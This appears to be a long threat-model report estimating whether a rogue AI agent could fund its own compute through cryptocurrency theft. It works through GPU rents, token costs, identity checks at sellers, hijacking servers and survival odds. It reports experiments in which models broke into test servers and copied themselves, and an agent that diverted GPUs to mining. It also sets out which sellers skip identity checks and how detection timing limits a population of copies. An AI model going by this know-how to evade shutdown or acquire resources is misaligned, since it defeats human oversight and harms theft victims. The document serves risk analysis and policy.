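A year has 8,760 hours, so a node costs

8 × 8,760 × hourly price = 70,080 × hourly price.

At $2.50 an hour, a reasonable guess for an H100 before the recent increases, that comes to about $175,000 a year. At $3.50, close to the median advertised price in October, it is about $245,000.

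| Chip and hourly price | Per month | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| H100 at $2.74 (transactions, October) | $16,000 | $192,000 |
| H100 at $3.50 (rounded median) | $20,400 | $245,000 |
| H100 at $6.88 (AWS) | $40,200 | $482,000 |
| H200 at $6.53 (Ornn, late 2026) | $38,100 | $458,000 |
| B200 at $9.52 (28 November) | $55,600 | $667,000 |

A sensible central estimate for running an agent that needs only one H100 node is $20,400 a month, with a plausible range of $16,000 to $40,000.

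Starting a second copy costs very little compared with keeping it running. Transferring the 525 GB of weights at one gigabit per second would take about 70 minutes, and renting the new node for that time would cost about $33.

### One node can serve many agents

A GPU has to read the model's weights from memory to produce each word, and this often takes longer than the calculations. If several agents are waiting for a word, the GPU can read the weights once and use them for all of them, so serving ten agents takes much less than ten times as long as serving one. Agents also spend a lot of time waiting for a program to finish or a web page to load, and a node with only one agent would be idle then.

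The number of agents that can share a node depends partly on working memory, because each agent needs space for its own text. Suppose each agent needs 5 GB, a figure invented for illustration. Running Mistral Large 4 at 4 bits leaves 115 GB free on an H100 node, enough for about 20 agents with a little to spare. Each agent's share of the rent is then about $1,000 a month.

At 4 bits, an H200 node has 603 GB left over, enough for about 100 agents with room to spare. The node costs nearly twice as much, but each agent's share falls to about $380. The saving would be smaller if running 100 agents made the node too slow, or if the agents kept so much text in context that each needed more than 5 GB.

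For an agent trying to survive, though, the rent of a whole node may be the more relevant cost. Twenty agents on one node would all stop if the provider switched it off, and a backup node elsewhere would bring the total rent to about $41,000 a month.

### Paying by the token

Most people who use large models pay a company for each token instead of renting GPUs. A token here is a fragment of a word that the model reads or writes, and has nothing to do with cryptocurrency. The company keeps its nodes busy by combining requests from many customers, so a single agent can share the cost of a node without having to find nineteen others.

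Agents use far more tokens than people chatting with a model do, because at every step the model has to process everything that has happened so far. Companies usually charge less for cached tokens, which are text that the model has recently processed and whose results the company has stored. WEKA's *What It Actually Costs to Run Intelligence at Scale* estimates that cached tokens make up about 80% of what agents consume. WEKA has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells storage for these systems, but we would expect a high share given how agents work.

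Suppose an agent takes 2,000 steps a day. At each step it reads an average of 50,000 tokens and writes 500, so in a day it reads 100 million and writes 1 million. With invented but plausible prices for an open-weight model, the day's bill is:

- $20 for 20 million new tokens, at $1 per million.
- $8 for 80 million cached tokens, at $0.10 per million.
- $4 for 1 million written tokens, at $4 per million.

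The total is $32, or about $970 a month. Without the discount for cached tokens, it would be $104 a day.

The model fees in CyberChainBench provide a check on this estimate. Each case has a half-hour limit, so an agent that used the full time on every case would complete 48 a day. DeepSeek V4 Pro, at $0.37 a case, would cost about $18 a day, or $540 a month. GPT-5.5, at $2.39 a case, would cost about $115 a day, or $3,500 a month. Round-the-clock use would cost more if most cases finished well before the limit, because the agent would get through more of them.

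Qu and colleagues cite a similar figure from MiniMax, which reports that its open-weight model M2.5 costs about $1 an hour to run in certain configurations, or about $730 a month. They also warn that some popular agent scaffolding uses a very large number of tokens, so the same model could cost much more to run with it.

Tokens cost $730 a month per agent, so renting one H100 node costs as much as buying tokens for 28 agents. If the node can serve only 20 agents, buying tokens is cheaper even when the node is full. Renting becomes cheaper on an H200 node shared by 100 agents, at $380 each. A lone agent would save a lot of money by buying tokens, but it would depend on a company that could refuse to serve it.

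The cost gap between renting GPUs and paying per token widened in 2026. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that GPU rents are rising while token prices plunge, and attributes the plunge to cheaper open-weight models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Phillips argues that AI companies' costs exceed what they can charge by a growing margin. If so, investors are in effect paying part of every customer's bill, possibly including a rogue agent's. Token prices might rise again if investors stopped covering the losses.

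### The rest of the bill

In the equation that Qu and colleagues use, an agent funds itself when its expected revenue over some period is at least equal to

operating cost = inference + tools + cloud + transaction fees + retries.

Most of these costs are given without amounts, so the estimates below are rough. Running the model (inference) is by far the largest cost.

Tools are outside services the agent pays for, including other AI models. An agent built on a cheap open-weight model might use a better one for its hardest problems. At the CyberChainBench rate, an hour of GPT-5.5 a day would cost about $145 a month. Some paid access to search or blockchain data brings the estimate to $200 a month. An agent could spend anywhere from nothing to several thousand dollars on tools.

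Cloud costs cover the ordinary server that runs the agent's scaffolding and stores its files and keys. Nebius charges $0.015 an hour for each virtual processor and $0.0045 an hour for each gibibyte of memory (slightly more than a gigabyte). A modest server with four virtual processors and 16 gibibytes of memory would cost about $96 a month before storage. An agent that rents a whole GPU node can use the node's own processors instead.

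Transaction fees depend on the blockchain and how busy it is. A hundred payments a month would cost $100 in fees, assuming a fee of $1 each. This excludes laundering costs, which the share *k* already covers.

Retries are harder to estimate because they mostly waste spending already counted under other items. If a quarter of the agent's work fails and it runs all day anyway, it gets less useful work for the same inference bill. The table therefore moves a quarter of the inference cost into a separate row for retries.

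| Monthly cost | Buys tokens at $1 an hour | Rents an H100 node alone |
|---|---|---|
| Inference for successful work | $548 | $15,330 |
| Retries | $182 | $5,110 |
| Tools | $200 | $200 |
| Cloud | $96 | included |
| Transaction fees | $100 | $100 |
| Total | about $1,130 | about $20,700 |

If the costs of tools, cloud and transaction fees were each three times the estimates, the first total would rise to about $1,900 and the second to about $21,300. These costs are significant for an agent that buys tokens but mostly negligible for one that rents a node.

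The table leaves out one-off costs, such as deposits and servers the agent pays for but never gets to use. It also uses market prices, but a provider willing to overlook doubts about a customer might charge more.

### Small, open and stolen models

A model with 30 billion parameters needs about 15 GB for its weights at 4 bits per parameter, so it fits on one gaming card with 24 GB of memory. On 3 December 2026, the price tracker *Cloud GPU Rental Live $/GB VRAM-hr & $/GPU-hr Index (Spot & On-Demand)* listed such cards at $0.17 to $0.22 an hour, or about $125 to $160 a month. A card with 48 GB cost $0.33 an hour, or about $240 a month. The tracker also listed an H200 at $0.50 an hour, 86% below the usual price, but this may be a placeholder rather than a real offer, because the tracker gave the same price for two quite different chips.

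A small model is cheap enough that almost any income would keep it running, but it might not be able to earn that income by theft. Even the self-copying models that Air and colleagues tested needed one or two data-centre GPUs. Two H100s would cost about $5,100 a month, which is far more than a gaming card but a quarter of the price of a node. Those models broke into test servers, which takes a different skill from finding a profitable flaw in a smart contract that other people have already searched.

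A leading open-weight model is more capable but costs more to run. In CyberChainBench, DeepSeek V4 Pro came fairly close to GPT-5.5 at less than a sixth of the cost per case, though the performance gap may be wider when the models have to find the flaws themselves. Other open-weight models did so much worse that an agent running on one of them could spend a lot and steal almost nothing.

The running cost of stolen frontier weights is the most uncertain, because the leading companies don't publish the size of their models. If a stolen model had about a trillion parameters, it would need the same hardware as Mistral Large 4. If it had 5 trillion (an invented figure), its weights would take up 2,500 GB at 4 bits and fit on two B200 nodes, which would cost about $99,000 a month at Nebius' list price. At 8 bits, it would need four nodes, which would cost about $199,000 a month.

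| Model | Hardware | Monthly rent |
|---|---|---|
| Small, 30 billion parameters, 4 bits | One 24 GB card | $125–$160 |
| Mistral Large 4, 4 bits | One H100 node | about $20,400 |
| Stolen frontier model, assumed 5 trillion parameters, 4 bits | Two B200 nodes | about $99,000 |

Heavy use of GPT-5.5 through an ordinary account would cost about $3,500 a month at the CyberChainBench rate. Running stolen weights could easily cost more than ten times as much as paying for access to a model of similar ability. The agent would no longer depend on the developer, but it would miss later improvements, so its advantage over open-weight models would probably shrink over time.

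Training a frontier successor would cost far more than running one copy. Three months on 50,000 H200s, the size of a cluster Anthropic leased from SpaceX, would cost about $550 million at SpaceX's asking price of $5 per GPU-hour. The same money would rent one H100 node for more than 2,000 years.

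## Could an agent with no legal identity obtain the computers?

An AI agent with money but no legal identity could probably rent a server today, because some hosting providers ask for very little proof of identity. Keeping the server would be harder, and renting hundreds would be much harder still. The agent could avoid paying rent by breaking into other people's computers, but few of those can run a large model.

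### What a seller can check

A company that rents out computers can block a customer at several points. It can ask for a phone number, company details or a passport when somebody opens an account. When the customer pays, a card company can refuse the charge, and a seller that takes cryptocurrency can check whether the paying address is linked to a known theft. Large cloud providers tend to limit how many GPUs a new customer can rent. An agent that needed eight might have to ask for a higher limit, which would give staff a reason to look at the account. Once the server is running, the company can watch for signs of abuse and suspend the account.

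A seller would have difficulty spotting a rogue agent by its activity, because an agent running a language model would look much like any other customer running one. Air and colleagues point out that large model transfers and GPU servers producing text are routine in the industry. A seller is more likely to act on an outside complaint or a request from investigators who have traced stolen money to the seller.

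The agent has to pass the entry checks only once per account, but it can lose the account on any day after that. Qu and colleagues describe the contest as a race, in which a population of copies lasts if

λ_spawn > λ_takedown,

meaning that copies start new copies faster than people shut them down. Suppose each copy makes *r* attempts a day to rent another server, each attempt works with probability *q*, and a copy lasts *L* days on average. The first rate is then *qr* and the second is 1/*L*, so the population grows if

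*qrL* > 1.

Suppose, for illustration, that each copy tries once a week and succeeds one time in five. If copies last 50 days, each succeeds about 1.4 times on average (*qrL*), and the population grows as long as it can pay the rent. If sellers find them after 30 days, the average falls to about 0.9 and the population shrinks. Catching agents sooner can therefore limit growth as much as a stricter check at sign-up.

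### Clouds, small renters, resellers and markets

Large cloud providers usually bill customers after the machines have been used. This is a form of credit, so the providers have a commercial reason to know who their customers are, whatever the law requires. They also have the most staff to look for abuse.

Smaller companies that rent out GPUs often ask for payment in advance, which removes one reason to check a customer's identity. Their checks vary a lot. The AI safety researcher Hjalmar Wijk wrote in an online discussion that he could buy or rent GPUs "with extremely minimal KYC [know-your-customer checks] from tons of different places". Another participant reported renting three servers with eight H100s each the previous week without any identity check. These accounts of their own experience as customers are good evidence that some sellers skip formal checks, but weaker evidence that a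 seller would serve an agent paying with stolen cryptocurrency.

A model reseller buys output from AI companies and sells it to its own customers. An AI company can still cut off the reseller or ask it to drop a customer, so an agent that used a reseller would depend on two companies instead of one.

Decentralised markets use software to match GPU owners with renters, who often pay in cryptocurrency. No single company approves every customer, although somebody usually maintains the software and an owner can refuse a job. These markets suit a small model that fits on one GPU better than a large one that needs eight linked GPUs in the same building. Allen and colleagues say that decentralised infrastructure has no real adoption yet in mainstream AI, and that its supporters still need to compare its costs rigorously with those of ordinary providers.

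The GPU shortage of 2026 probably made all of these sellers choosier, because a company with a waiting list gains little by accepting a customer it has doubts about.

### Paying in cryptocurrency

Qu and colleagues report that some services already accept cryptocurrency for model output, and that cloud services that accept it are emerging. They also describe payment systems built for software, such as x402 and Google's AP2, which a machine could use to authorise and complete a purchase without a person. They conclude that the parts a self-funding agent would need already exist.

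An agent that can pay in cryptocurrency still needs a seller willing to serve it without proof of identity. A company that accepts stablecoins can ask for a passport first. Qu and colleagues give examples of services that take cryptocurrency, but they don't estimate how many would also serve a customer who can't prove an identity.

Allen and colleagues are more cautious about the payments themselves. They think cryptocurrency is promising for AI agents because its fees are low and it doesn't assume that every account has a human owner. But they want its supporters to demonstrate measurable benefits over centralised alternatives, not just show that such payments are possible. If cryptocurrency becomes the usual way for AI agents to pay, a rogue agent's anonymous payments will look normal. But if agents mostly use ordinary payment companies, most will probably pay through an account that belongs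 to a person or a company, and an agent without one will stand out.

Cryptocurrency payments are easier to trace than cash. Unless the agent launders the stolen money well, investigators may trace it to a computer provider, even months later, and ask which server it paid for.

### Rules on identifying customers

In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed a rule that, according to its Bureau of Industry and Security, would have required American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to run customer identification programmes and collect "know your customer" information. Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* compares this to bank regulation, and adds that the rule would have let the government prohibit providers from serving certain customers.

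Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Proposes "Know Your Customer" Requirements* (2024) explains that the proposed rule would have required providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and determine whether foreign entities were using American data centres to train AI models. The rule was based on a 2021 presidential order on malicious cyber activity and President Biden's later order on AI.

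The Commerce Department's proposed rule on identity checks for cloud customers had not become law more than a year after it was proposed. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an AI policy database entry based on a March 2025 copy of the proposal, lists it as neither enacted nor finalised, and it appears to have stalled since. President Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, but that did not cancel the 2021 order, so the department may still have a legal basis for the checks.

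If the rule had taken effect, it would have made renting computers harder for a rogue agent, but not impossible. An agent has no nationality and could claim to be American, so the rule's effect would have depended largely on how providers checked whether customers were foreign. The requirement to report AI training would not have covered an agent that only ran an existing model. The rule would have applied to foreign companies only if they resold American computing.

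An identity check can also identify someone who is only a front. The launderers that ICIJ traced held accounts at large exchanges that were supposed to know their customers. Qu and colleagues note that online platforms already let AI agents hire people for tasks in the physical world, and a person hired to open an account might not know who was really paying. Still, the check would give investigators the name of somebody to question, which an anonymous payment would not.

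### The dispute over blocking purchases

In forum comments on Segerie's *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (2024), AI safety researchers argued about whether anyone could stop rogue agents from buying computing power. The post calls for an international treaty to prevent the spread of AI systems that can copy themselves. Segerie supposes a GPU costs $1 an hour and asks whether an AI system could keep earning that much. If it could, the number of copies would grow roughly exponentially until it levelled off.

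Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, disagreed in a comment in *All of Richard_Ngo's Comments + Replies*. He accepted that the crimes might be hard to stop but thought that "the 'paying for compute' part is relatively easy to stop". He also argued that the more labour the agents have, the easier they are to detect and shut down.

Wijk replied to Ngo that shutting down every rogue agent could be quite tough, because many GPUs are privately owned and nobody tracks them. Agents might also recruit people to buy hardware for them, and other countries might keep laxer controls if the US and its allies tightened theirs. Another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, also replied to Ngo. He doubted that governments could easily lock down even legitimate computing, since they would have to control everyone who bought or rented machines with eight H100s.

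Ngo's claim seems right about what governments could do. Fairly few companies rent out data-centre GPUs (AIMultiple's price survey covers 69), and most have an office and a bank account that a regulator can reach. The claim is weaker as a forecast of what governments will do, because the American proposal stalled even though it would have been only a modest first step.

His point about detection holds for one large operation but less well for many small ones. Wijk imagines dozens or hundreds of separate groups of agents, each with its own security, and compares them to insurgents and hacker networks, which governments have found hard to eliminate. But unlike human insurgents, who differ from one another, copies of one model may choose similar providers and make similar mistakes, so whatever exposes one group could help investigators find the rest.

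Greenblatt guessed that the weights of a leading model might take up 5 TB even at 4 bits per parameter, so a single copy would need 8 to 12 of these machines. At October's rents, that would cost between $163,000 and $245,000 a month. A new customer placing such an order would attract more attention than one renting a single server, and a seller could reasonably question buyers of that size without inconveniencing many other customers. The lockdown that Greenblatt thought difficult would therefore be hardest to enforce against agents that run on one machine, such as those using an open-weight model.

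The two sides disagree less than it first appears. Wijk agreed that limiting the scale of rogue agents is "certainly possible", and said it would be surprising if the agents could compete with legitimate organisations that have many more GPUs. The two sides still disagree about whether anyone could remove the last few agents, and whether a few would matter.

According to Longterm Wiki's summary, a 2024 METR analysis found no decisive barrier to rogue agents acquiring very large amounts of computing, including by buying hardware without legal standing, but METR's researchers disagreed about whether minimally capable agents would ever exceed the equivalent of 10,000 H100s. That is 1,250 eight-GPU servers, or about 18 at each of the 69 companies in AIMultiple's survey. One company might overlook 18 servers, but for agents to reach that total unnoticed, nearly all 69 companies would have to overlook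 that many.

### Breaking in instead of paying

An agent that could take over other people's computers would not need to pass an identity check or pay rent. In more than 1,000 runs, Air and colleagues gave agents the address of one of their deliberately vulnerable servers and told them to install a working copy of a model there. A run succeeded if the copy answered questions.

Some models refused, so the success rate depends on whether refusals count as failures.

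| Model | Successes | Excluding refusals | Counting refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 | 33% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The open-weight Qwen models copied themselves. The Claude and GPT agents installed a Qwen model instead, so the 81% measures how well Opus 4.6 can set up a weaker model on somebody else's machine.

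Success rates rose quickly between generations, with nine months separating Opus 4 (May 2025) from Opus 4.6 (February 2026). Breaking in was usually easier than producing a working copy. The larger Qwen model gained full control of the server in 64% of the runs it didn't refuse but produced a working copy in only 19%. Breaking in might be the harder step on the real internet, because the test servers had an exploitable flaw and no other defences, and they stored login details where an intruder could find them.

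Air and colleagues also tested whether the copies could repeat the process. They set up four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and started Qwen3.6-27B on the first. With no further human help, it copied itself to the second, and each copy then broke into the next machine. Making all three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes. This demonstration shows that such a chain can work, but not how often it would. In separate tests with the larger Qwen model, the success rate was 9% at the second step and 6% at the third.

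The agents in the experiment did not have to search for targets. Each agent knew which server to attack, and every server had the GPUs it needed. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck in practice would probably be finding servers that have suitable GPUs, are reachable, and are easy to break into. Such servers are still a small fraction of those on the internet, although that fraction is growing and capable models are getting smaller.

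The condition *qrL* > 1 also applies to hijacked machines, with *r* now the number of suitable servers each copy finds and attacks per day. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. If a copy lasted that long and 33% of its attacks succeeded, it would need to find a suitable server about every three days. If only 1% of attacks on real servers succeeded, it would need to find ten a day, or 100 a day if owners also noticed within a day. Nobody has measured *r*, so we can't tell from the experiment whether a population of such agents would grow or die out.

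### Hijacked and rented machines compared

Hijacking computers gives an agent less choice of hardware than renting them, because it can use only what its victims own. The Qwen models ran on one or two GPUs, but a leading open-weight model needs a full GPU server, and stolen frontier weights may need several servers with fast connections between them. An agent is unlikely to find a group of such servers that it could break into and use undisturbed. Hijacking is therefore a realistic alternative to renting mainly for agents that run on small models, which are already cheap to host.

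An agent can keep a rented server for as long as it pays and the seller doesn't object, but it can use a hijacked one only until the owner notices. The 10-day median may overstate how long that takes, because it covers intrusions in general, many of which are designed to be quiet. A language model keeps GPUs busy and takes up capacity that the owner is paying for. An owner has good reason to investigate when a server worth $20,000 a month at 2026 rents slows down. In the ROME case, an agent diverted its developers' GPUs to mining and was discovered through firewall alerts.

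Discovery also has different consequences on rented and hijacked computers. A seller that finds a rogue agent's account suspicious can close it and perhaps keep the deposit, but may never learn that the customer was an AI. The owner of a hijacked machine can report a crime and may have a complete copy of the agent on disk, including its weights and instructions. Investigators could study that copy and warn others what to look for.

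Hijacked machines have many owners, so no single company can shut them all down. A paper on AI-driven computer worms, quoted in Jack Clark's newsletter on AI research, makes the same point. Air and colleagues found that each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, and that agents varied how they transferred and set up the model, which would make the copies harder to recognise. Defenders would have to find the machines one at a time or fix the flaws that let the agent in. If they fixed the flaws quickly, the agent would again need money to obtain computers.

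## Do the sums add up?

A typical cryptocurrency theft could pay for an AI agent's rented server for between two months and two years. An agent that bought its model's output by the token could run on the same money for at least three years, and perhaps for decades. Supporting a population of copies would be much harder, because they would compete for the same stolen money. If they took a tenth of what thieves get from flawed smart contracts in a year, they could pay for roughly 75 to 260 servers. These are new estimates, calculated from published figures for thefts, laundering and prices, with a few invented values, labelled as such, where no figure exists.

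### Break-even and the four levels

Qu and colleagues call an agent self-funding when

E[*R*] ≥ *C*,

where *R* is the agent's revenue over a chosen period and *C* is its operating cost over the same period. E[*R*] is the expected revenue, meaning the average over all the ways the period could go, weighted by how likely each one is. If an agent lives by theft, succeeds *s* times a year, takes *G* each time and can spend a share *k* of it, it breaks even when

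*skG* ≥ *C*.

Hacken recorded a median theft of $670,000 in the third quarter of 2026. If the thief could spend 60% of that, it would have $402,000. A node of eight H100s costs about $245,000 a year to rent at the October median price, so an agent renting one would need a theft of that size every 20 months. An agent that bought language-model tokens instead and spent $1,130 a month in total would need one every 30 years.

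Qu and colleagues use this condition to separate the first two of four levels of independence:

- **Level 1:** A person supplies the agent's accounts, computers and money, and can stop it by withdrawing them.
- **Level 2:** The agent controls its own funds and breaks even, but still depends on one host or account.
- **Level 3:** The agent can also start copies on new machines and pass on its keys, rules and memory. It persists if copies start faster than people shut them down, or λ_spawn > λ_takedown.
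- **Level 4:** The agent can also change its own strategies, tools and code, test the changes and undo the ones that fail.

An agent doesn't have to reach these levels in order. The agents that copied themselves between hacked test servers had no income, so they had some of the ability level 3 requires without reaching level 2. Conversely, an agent could have enough money for ten years but no way to rent a second server.

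An agent that steals for its income needs level 4. Developers fix flaws and other thieves use them up, so an agent that can't find new ways to steal will eventually stop earning. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of adaptation is still unreliable and that an agent's attempts to improve itself can damage abilities it already had.

They also give some evidence about honest income. On the Remote Labor Index, a test of freelance projects, even leading agents completed only about 2.5% of the work in 2025, though newer models may do considerably better. Another agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. At that rate, it would make about $870 a month, most of the $1,130 that a token-buying agent needs but only 4% of the rent on a node. An agent with very low costs might therefore not need to steal.

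### What one theft pays for

A node-year is the cost of renting one node for a year, here $245,000. The table below uses a low spendable share of 30% and a high one of 80%, roughly the range for the thefts of 2025. It also includes a second, much lower median from CertiK's *Hack3d H1 2026 Report*, which covers 344 incidents in the first half of 2026.

| Gross theft | Node time at 30% spendable | Node time at 80% spendable |
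|---|---|---|
| $4,500 (average personal wallet) | 2 days | 5 days |
| $138,703 (CertiK median) | 2 months | 5 months |
| $670,000 (Hacken median) | 10 months | 2.2 years |
| $10 million | 12 years | 33 years |
| $1 billion | 1,200 years | 3,300 years |

The size of the theft affects the node time far more than anything else. The largest theft in the table is about 220,000 times the smallest, and even the choice between the two medians changes the node time almost fivefold. Moving from the low spendable share to the high one multiplies the node time by only 2.7.

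Rent matters about as much as the spendable share. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, a reasonable price before the increases of 2026, a node cost $175,000 a year, and $402,000 would have paid for 2.3 years. The same sum pays for 1.6 years at $3.50, and for 10 months at the $6.88 that AWS charges. iXBT's *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026) reports an index from the data company Silicon Data in which the H100 was close to $3 in August, a price at which the money would last 1.9 years.

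An agent that bought tokens could run about 18 times as long on the same money. One average wallet theft would pay for five weeks to three months, and the median theft in CertiK's data would pay for three to eight years.

The last two rows are less useful as a forecast. Only 9 of the 107 thefts Hacken counted in the third quarter brought $10 million or more, and the FBI blames North Korea for the Bybit and Binance thefts, which each exceeded $1 billion. Very large thefts can also fall well below the 30% share. iProUP's *El mercado cripto sufrió más de 100 ataques en 3 meses* describes two examples from that quarter:

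- Attackers created about 4,000 unbacked tokens on Liquid Network, a system linked to Bitcoin, and used them to withdraw real bitcoin worth $320 million. People who described themselves as ethical hackers returned $272 million.
- A thief took $120 million from Tectonic, a lending service on the Cronos blockchain. The operators of the blockchain reversed 114 minutes of its history and undid transactions involving about $111 million.

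If the thief kept everything else, the Tectonic theft brought in less than $9 million, or about 7% of the gross. That would still be enough to rent a node for 36 years.

These two cases seem to account for nearly all of the $387 million that victims recovered that quarter, which was a third of everything stolen. In the other 105 incidents, thieves took about $740 million and returned only about $4 million. The typical thief that quarter therefore kept a much larger share of the stolen money than the overall recovery rate suggests.

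The first half of 2026 followed the same pattern. Sypalo and Syrotin (2026) counted 224 thefts in *Crypto Hacks H1 2026*, an analysis for the tracing company Global Ledger. Victims recovered 10.9% of the stolen money, but they recovered something in only 16 cases. In three of those, including the theft of $18.4 million from Rhea Finance, the attackers kept a bounty of about 10% and returned the rest. The bounty from Rhea would be about $1.8 million, which would pay for 7.5 node-years.

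### A profit of $218

The search of 2,849 contracts by Xiao and colleagues comes closest to a real balance sheet for an AI thief. GPT-5 found flaws worth $3,694 for $3,476 in model fees, which left $218, or 5.9% of the takings. An agent that lost more than 5.9% of the takings to freezing, other fees and price changes would have lost money on the search.

That standard is hard to meet, since fees and poor prices alone used up about 9% of the unfrozen money the Binance thieves moved on Tron. An agent able to spend 80% of the $3,694 would have lost $521 overall, and at 30% it would have lost about $2,370.

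The search found too little money to pay an agent's costs, even with a better margin. It covered six months of new crypto tokens on one blockchain, and renting a node for six months costs about $122,500. Even if searching had been free and laundering perfect, the money from the two flaws would have paid 3% of that rent, or about half the costs of an agent that bought AI model tokens instead of renting a node.

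There was more to steal elsewhere on the same blockchain. Sypalo and Syrotin counted 50 thefts on BNB Smart Chain (the current name of Binance Smart Chain) in the first half of 2026, averaging $520,000 each, or about $26 million in total. An agent would need to find flaws like the ones behind these thefts, in contracts that other people have more reason to check.

The price of the model affects the margin more than the spendable share does. In the exploit test run by Huang and colleagues, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.37 per case, Claude Opus 4.7 cost $4.45 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost $14.92. Gemini was 40 times as expensive as DeepSeek and scored much worse, at 20.2% against 36.6%. Applying those prices to the 2,849 contracts gives very different results:

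| Fee per contract | Cost of the search | Result before laundering |
|---|---|---|
| $0.37 (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | $1,054 | profit of $2,640 |
| $1.22 (GPT-5, actual) | $3,476 | profit of $218 |
| $4.45 (Opus 4.7) | $12,678 | loss of $8,984 |
| $14.92 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | $42,507 | loss of $38,813 |

At DeepSeek's price, the agent could lose 71% of its takings and still break even. But Huang and colleagues told the models where each flaw was, so a full search might cost more per contract. A cheaper model might also miss a flaw. If DeepSeek had found only the less valuable one, worth about $1,200, its profit before laundering would have been around $140.

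The margin also depends on timing. At the larger flaw's June value of nearly $19,000, GPT-5 would have found about $20,200 in total, and the agent could have lost 83% of that and still covered the cost of the search.

An agent could also spread the cost of finding a flaw over several victims. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* describes the value of an attack with a simple formula, which the 2025 paper gives as

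value = (profit per exploit × number of victims) − cost of finding and developing the exploit.

The paper uses this to explain why attackers have rarely targeted software with few users. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users costs less to develop than one for a program with 10 million, but not 1,000 times less.

The same reasoning applies to contracts. GPT-5's fees came to $1,738 for each vulnerable contract it found, and the average exploit brought in $1,847. If the same flaw had existed in ten contracts holding similar amounts, one discovery would have been worth $18,470, and just over 9% of that would have covered the agent's search costs. This is plausible because developers often copy one another's code, but a theft from the first contract would alert anyone watching the other nine.

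Falling token use would also lower the cost. Xiao and colleagues say it let an attacker get about 3.4 times as many exploits for the same money as six months earlier. If the cost of the whole search had fallen by the same factor, it would have been about $1,000. However, they measured the saving only on successful attacks, and they don't report whether models also use fewer tokens on safe contracts.

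### Rare income and constant rent

The break-even condition compares averages, but an agent has to pay its rent from the money it has at the time. Qu and colleagues argue that an agent could sustain itself even if it were profitable only intermittently, but that is true only if its reserves last through the unprofitable periods.

Suppose that successful thefts happen at random, at an average rate of *s* a year, and that each one leaves the agent with $402,000. The chance of no success in *T* years is

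e^(−*sT*),

where e is about 2.718. At the old rent of $175,000 a year, the money lasts 2.3 years, and an agent with an average of one success a year has a 10% chance of running out before the next theft. At the late-2026 rent of $245,000, the money lasts 1.64 years and the chance is 19%. Its average income is still 64% higher than its costs.

Surviving one gap isn't enough, because the agent faces another after the next theft. Let *m* be average income divided by cost. If the agent starts with the proceeds of one theft, its chance *q* of ever running out is the smallest solution of

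*q* = e^(−*m*(1−*q*)).

This is also a standard formula for the chance that a family line dies out, with thefts in place of children. Each theft funds the agent for a period in which it carries out an average of *m* more thefts, and each of those funds another such period.

| Successes a year | Average yearly income | Chance of running out before the next theft | Chance of ever running out |
|---|---|---|---|
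| 0.25 | $100,500 | 66% | 100% |
| 0.5 | $201,000 | 44% | 100% |
| 0.61 (break-even) | $245,000 | 37% | 100% |
| 1 | $402,000 | 19% | 34% |
| 2 | $804,000 | 4% | 4% |
| 4 | $1.6 million | 0.1% | 0.1% |

An agent that exactly breaks even is certain to run out of money eventually, because it will have a run of bad luck that its reserves can't cover. Meeting Qu and colleagues' condition is therefore necessary for lasting survival in this model, but not sufficient. They do mention that an agent would need reserves to cover failed work and variation in its income.

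An agent would be less likely to run out of money if it relied on many small thefts than on one large theft a year. Suppose it robs an average of 120 personal wallets a year, at $4,500 each, and can spend 60% of the money. Its average income is $324,000 a year, which is less than the $402,000 from one median theft. But if it starts with one month's rent in reserve, its chance of ever running out of money is about 1%, compared with 34% for an agent that starts with 20 months' rent and averages one median theft a year.

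This comparison assumes that the wallet thefts are independent, but an update to wallet software or the loss of a launderer could stop all of them at once. Also, no test has shown that an agent could rob 120 people a year.

Averages hide a similar problem with laundering. A 60% spendable share could mean that the agent keeps 60% of every theft, or that it keeps everything from six thefts in ten and nothing from the other four. Its average income is the same either way. But if it has $402,000 and successfully steals assets once a year on average, the chance that it runs out of money before receiving any more is 19% if it always keeps 60% and 37% if it keeps all or nothing. Recoveries tend to be all or nothing, since victims usually get nothing back but occasionally get almost everything.

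If laundering takes 45 days, as Chainalysis reports for large North Korean thefts, the delay raises the 19% to 22%. The delay matters much more before the first theft. Suppose somebody starts the agent with $100,000, an invented figure, which would rent a node for 149 days. The agent would have to steal something in the first 104 days to have the money by the time the rent was due. At one success a year, its chance of doing so is about 25%. An agent that bought tokens instead could wait more than seven years for its first theft.

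An agent that planned its spending around the average theft could also run out of money quickly. The mean theft in CertiK's report is $3.82 million, about 28 times the median. If the agent carried out one theft of the mean size each year and could spend 60% of the proceeds, it could afford nine nodes. If it rented nine nodes but then stole only the median amount, the money would last two weeks.

So far this section has treated the rent as unavoidable, and some designers have built systems that enforce it. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes an agent on a public blockchain whose account is charged automatically in every operating cycle. The agent doesn't authorise the payment and can't refuse it. If its balance falls below a set minimum, the blockchain rejects the next cycle and the agent stops.

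An agent on a rented node has more options. It could shut down the node when money ran low, keep its weights in cheap storage and use a small model until it could afford the large one again. This would make its reserves last much longer, but the small model might not be good enough to find the next opportunity for theft. If the agent stopped searching altogether, it would still run out of money eventually.

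The number of successes a year is the least certain input. Raising it from one to two reduces the chance of ever running out of money from 34% to 4%. Halving the rent would have the same effect, since only the ratio *m* matters, but rents, unlike success rates, are public. When Peng and colleagues tested agents on 22 new thefts, none made a profit, so the available evidence doesn't rule out a success rate close to zero.

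### How much computing the stolen money could support

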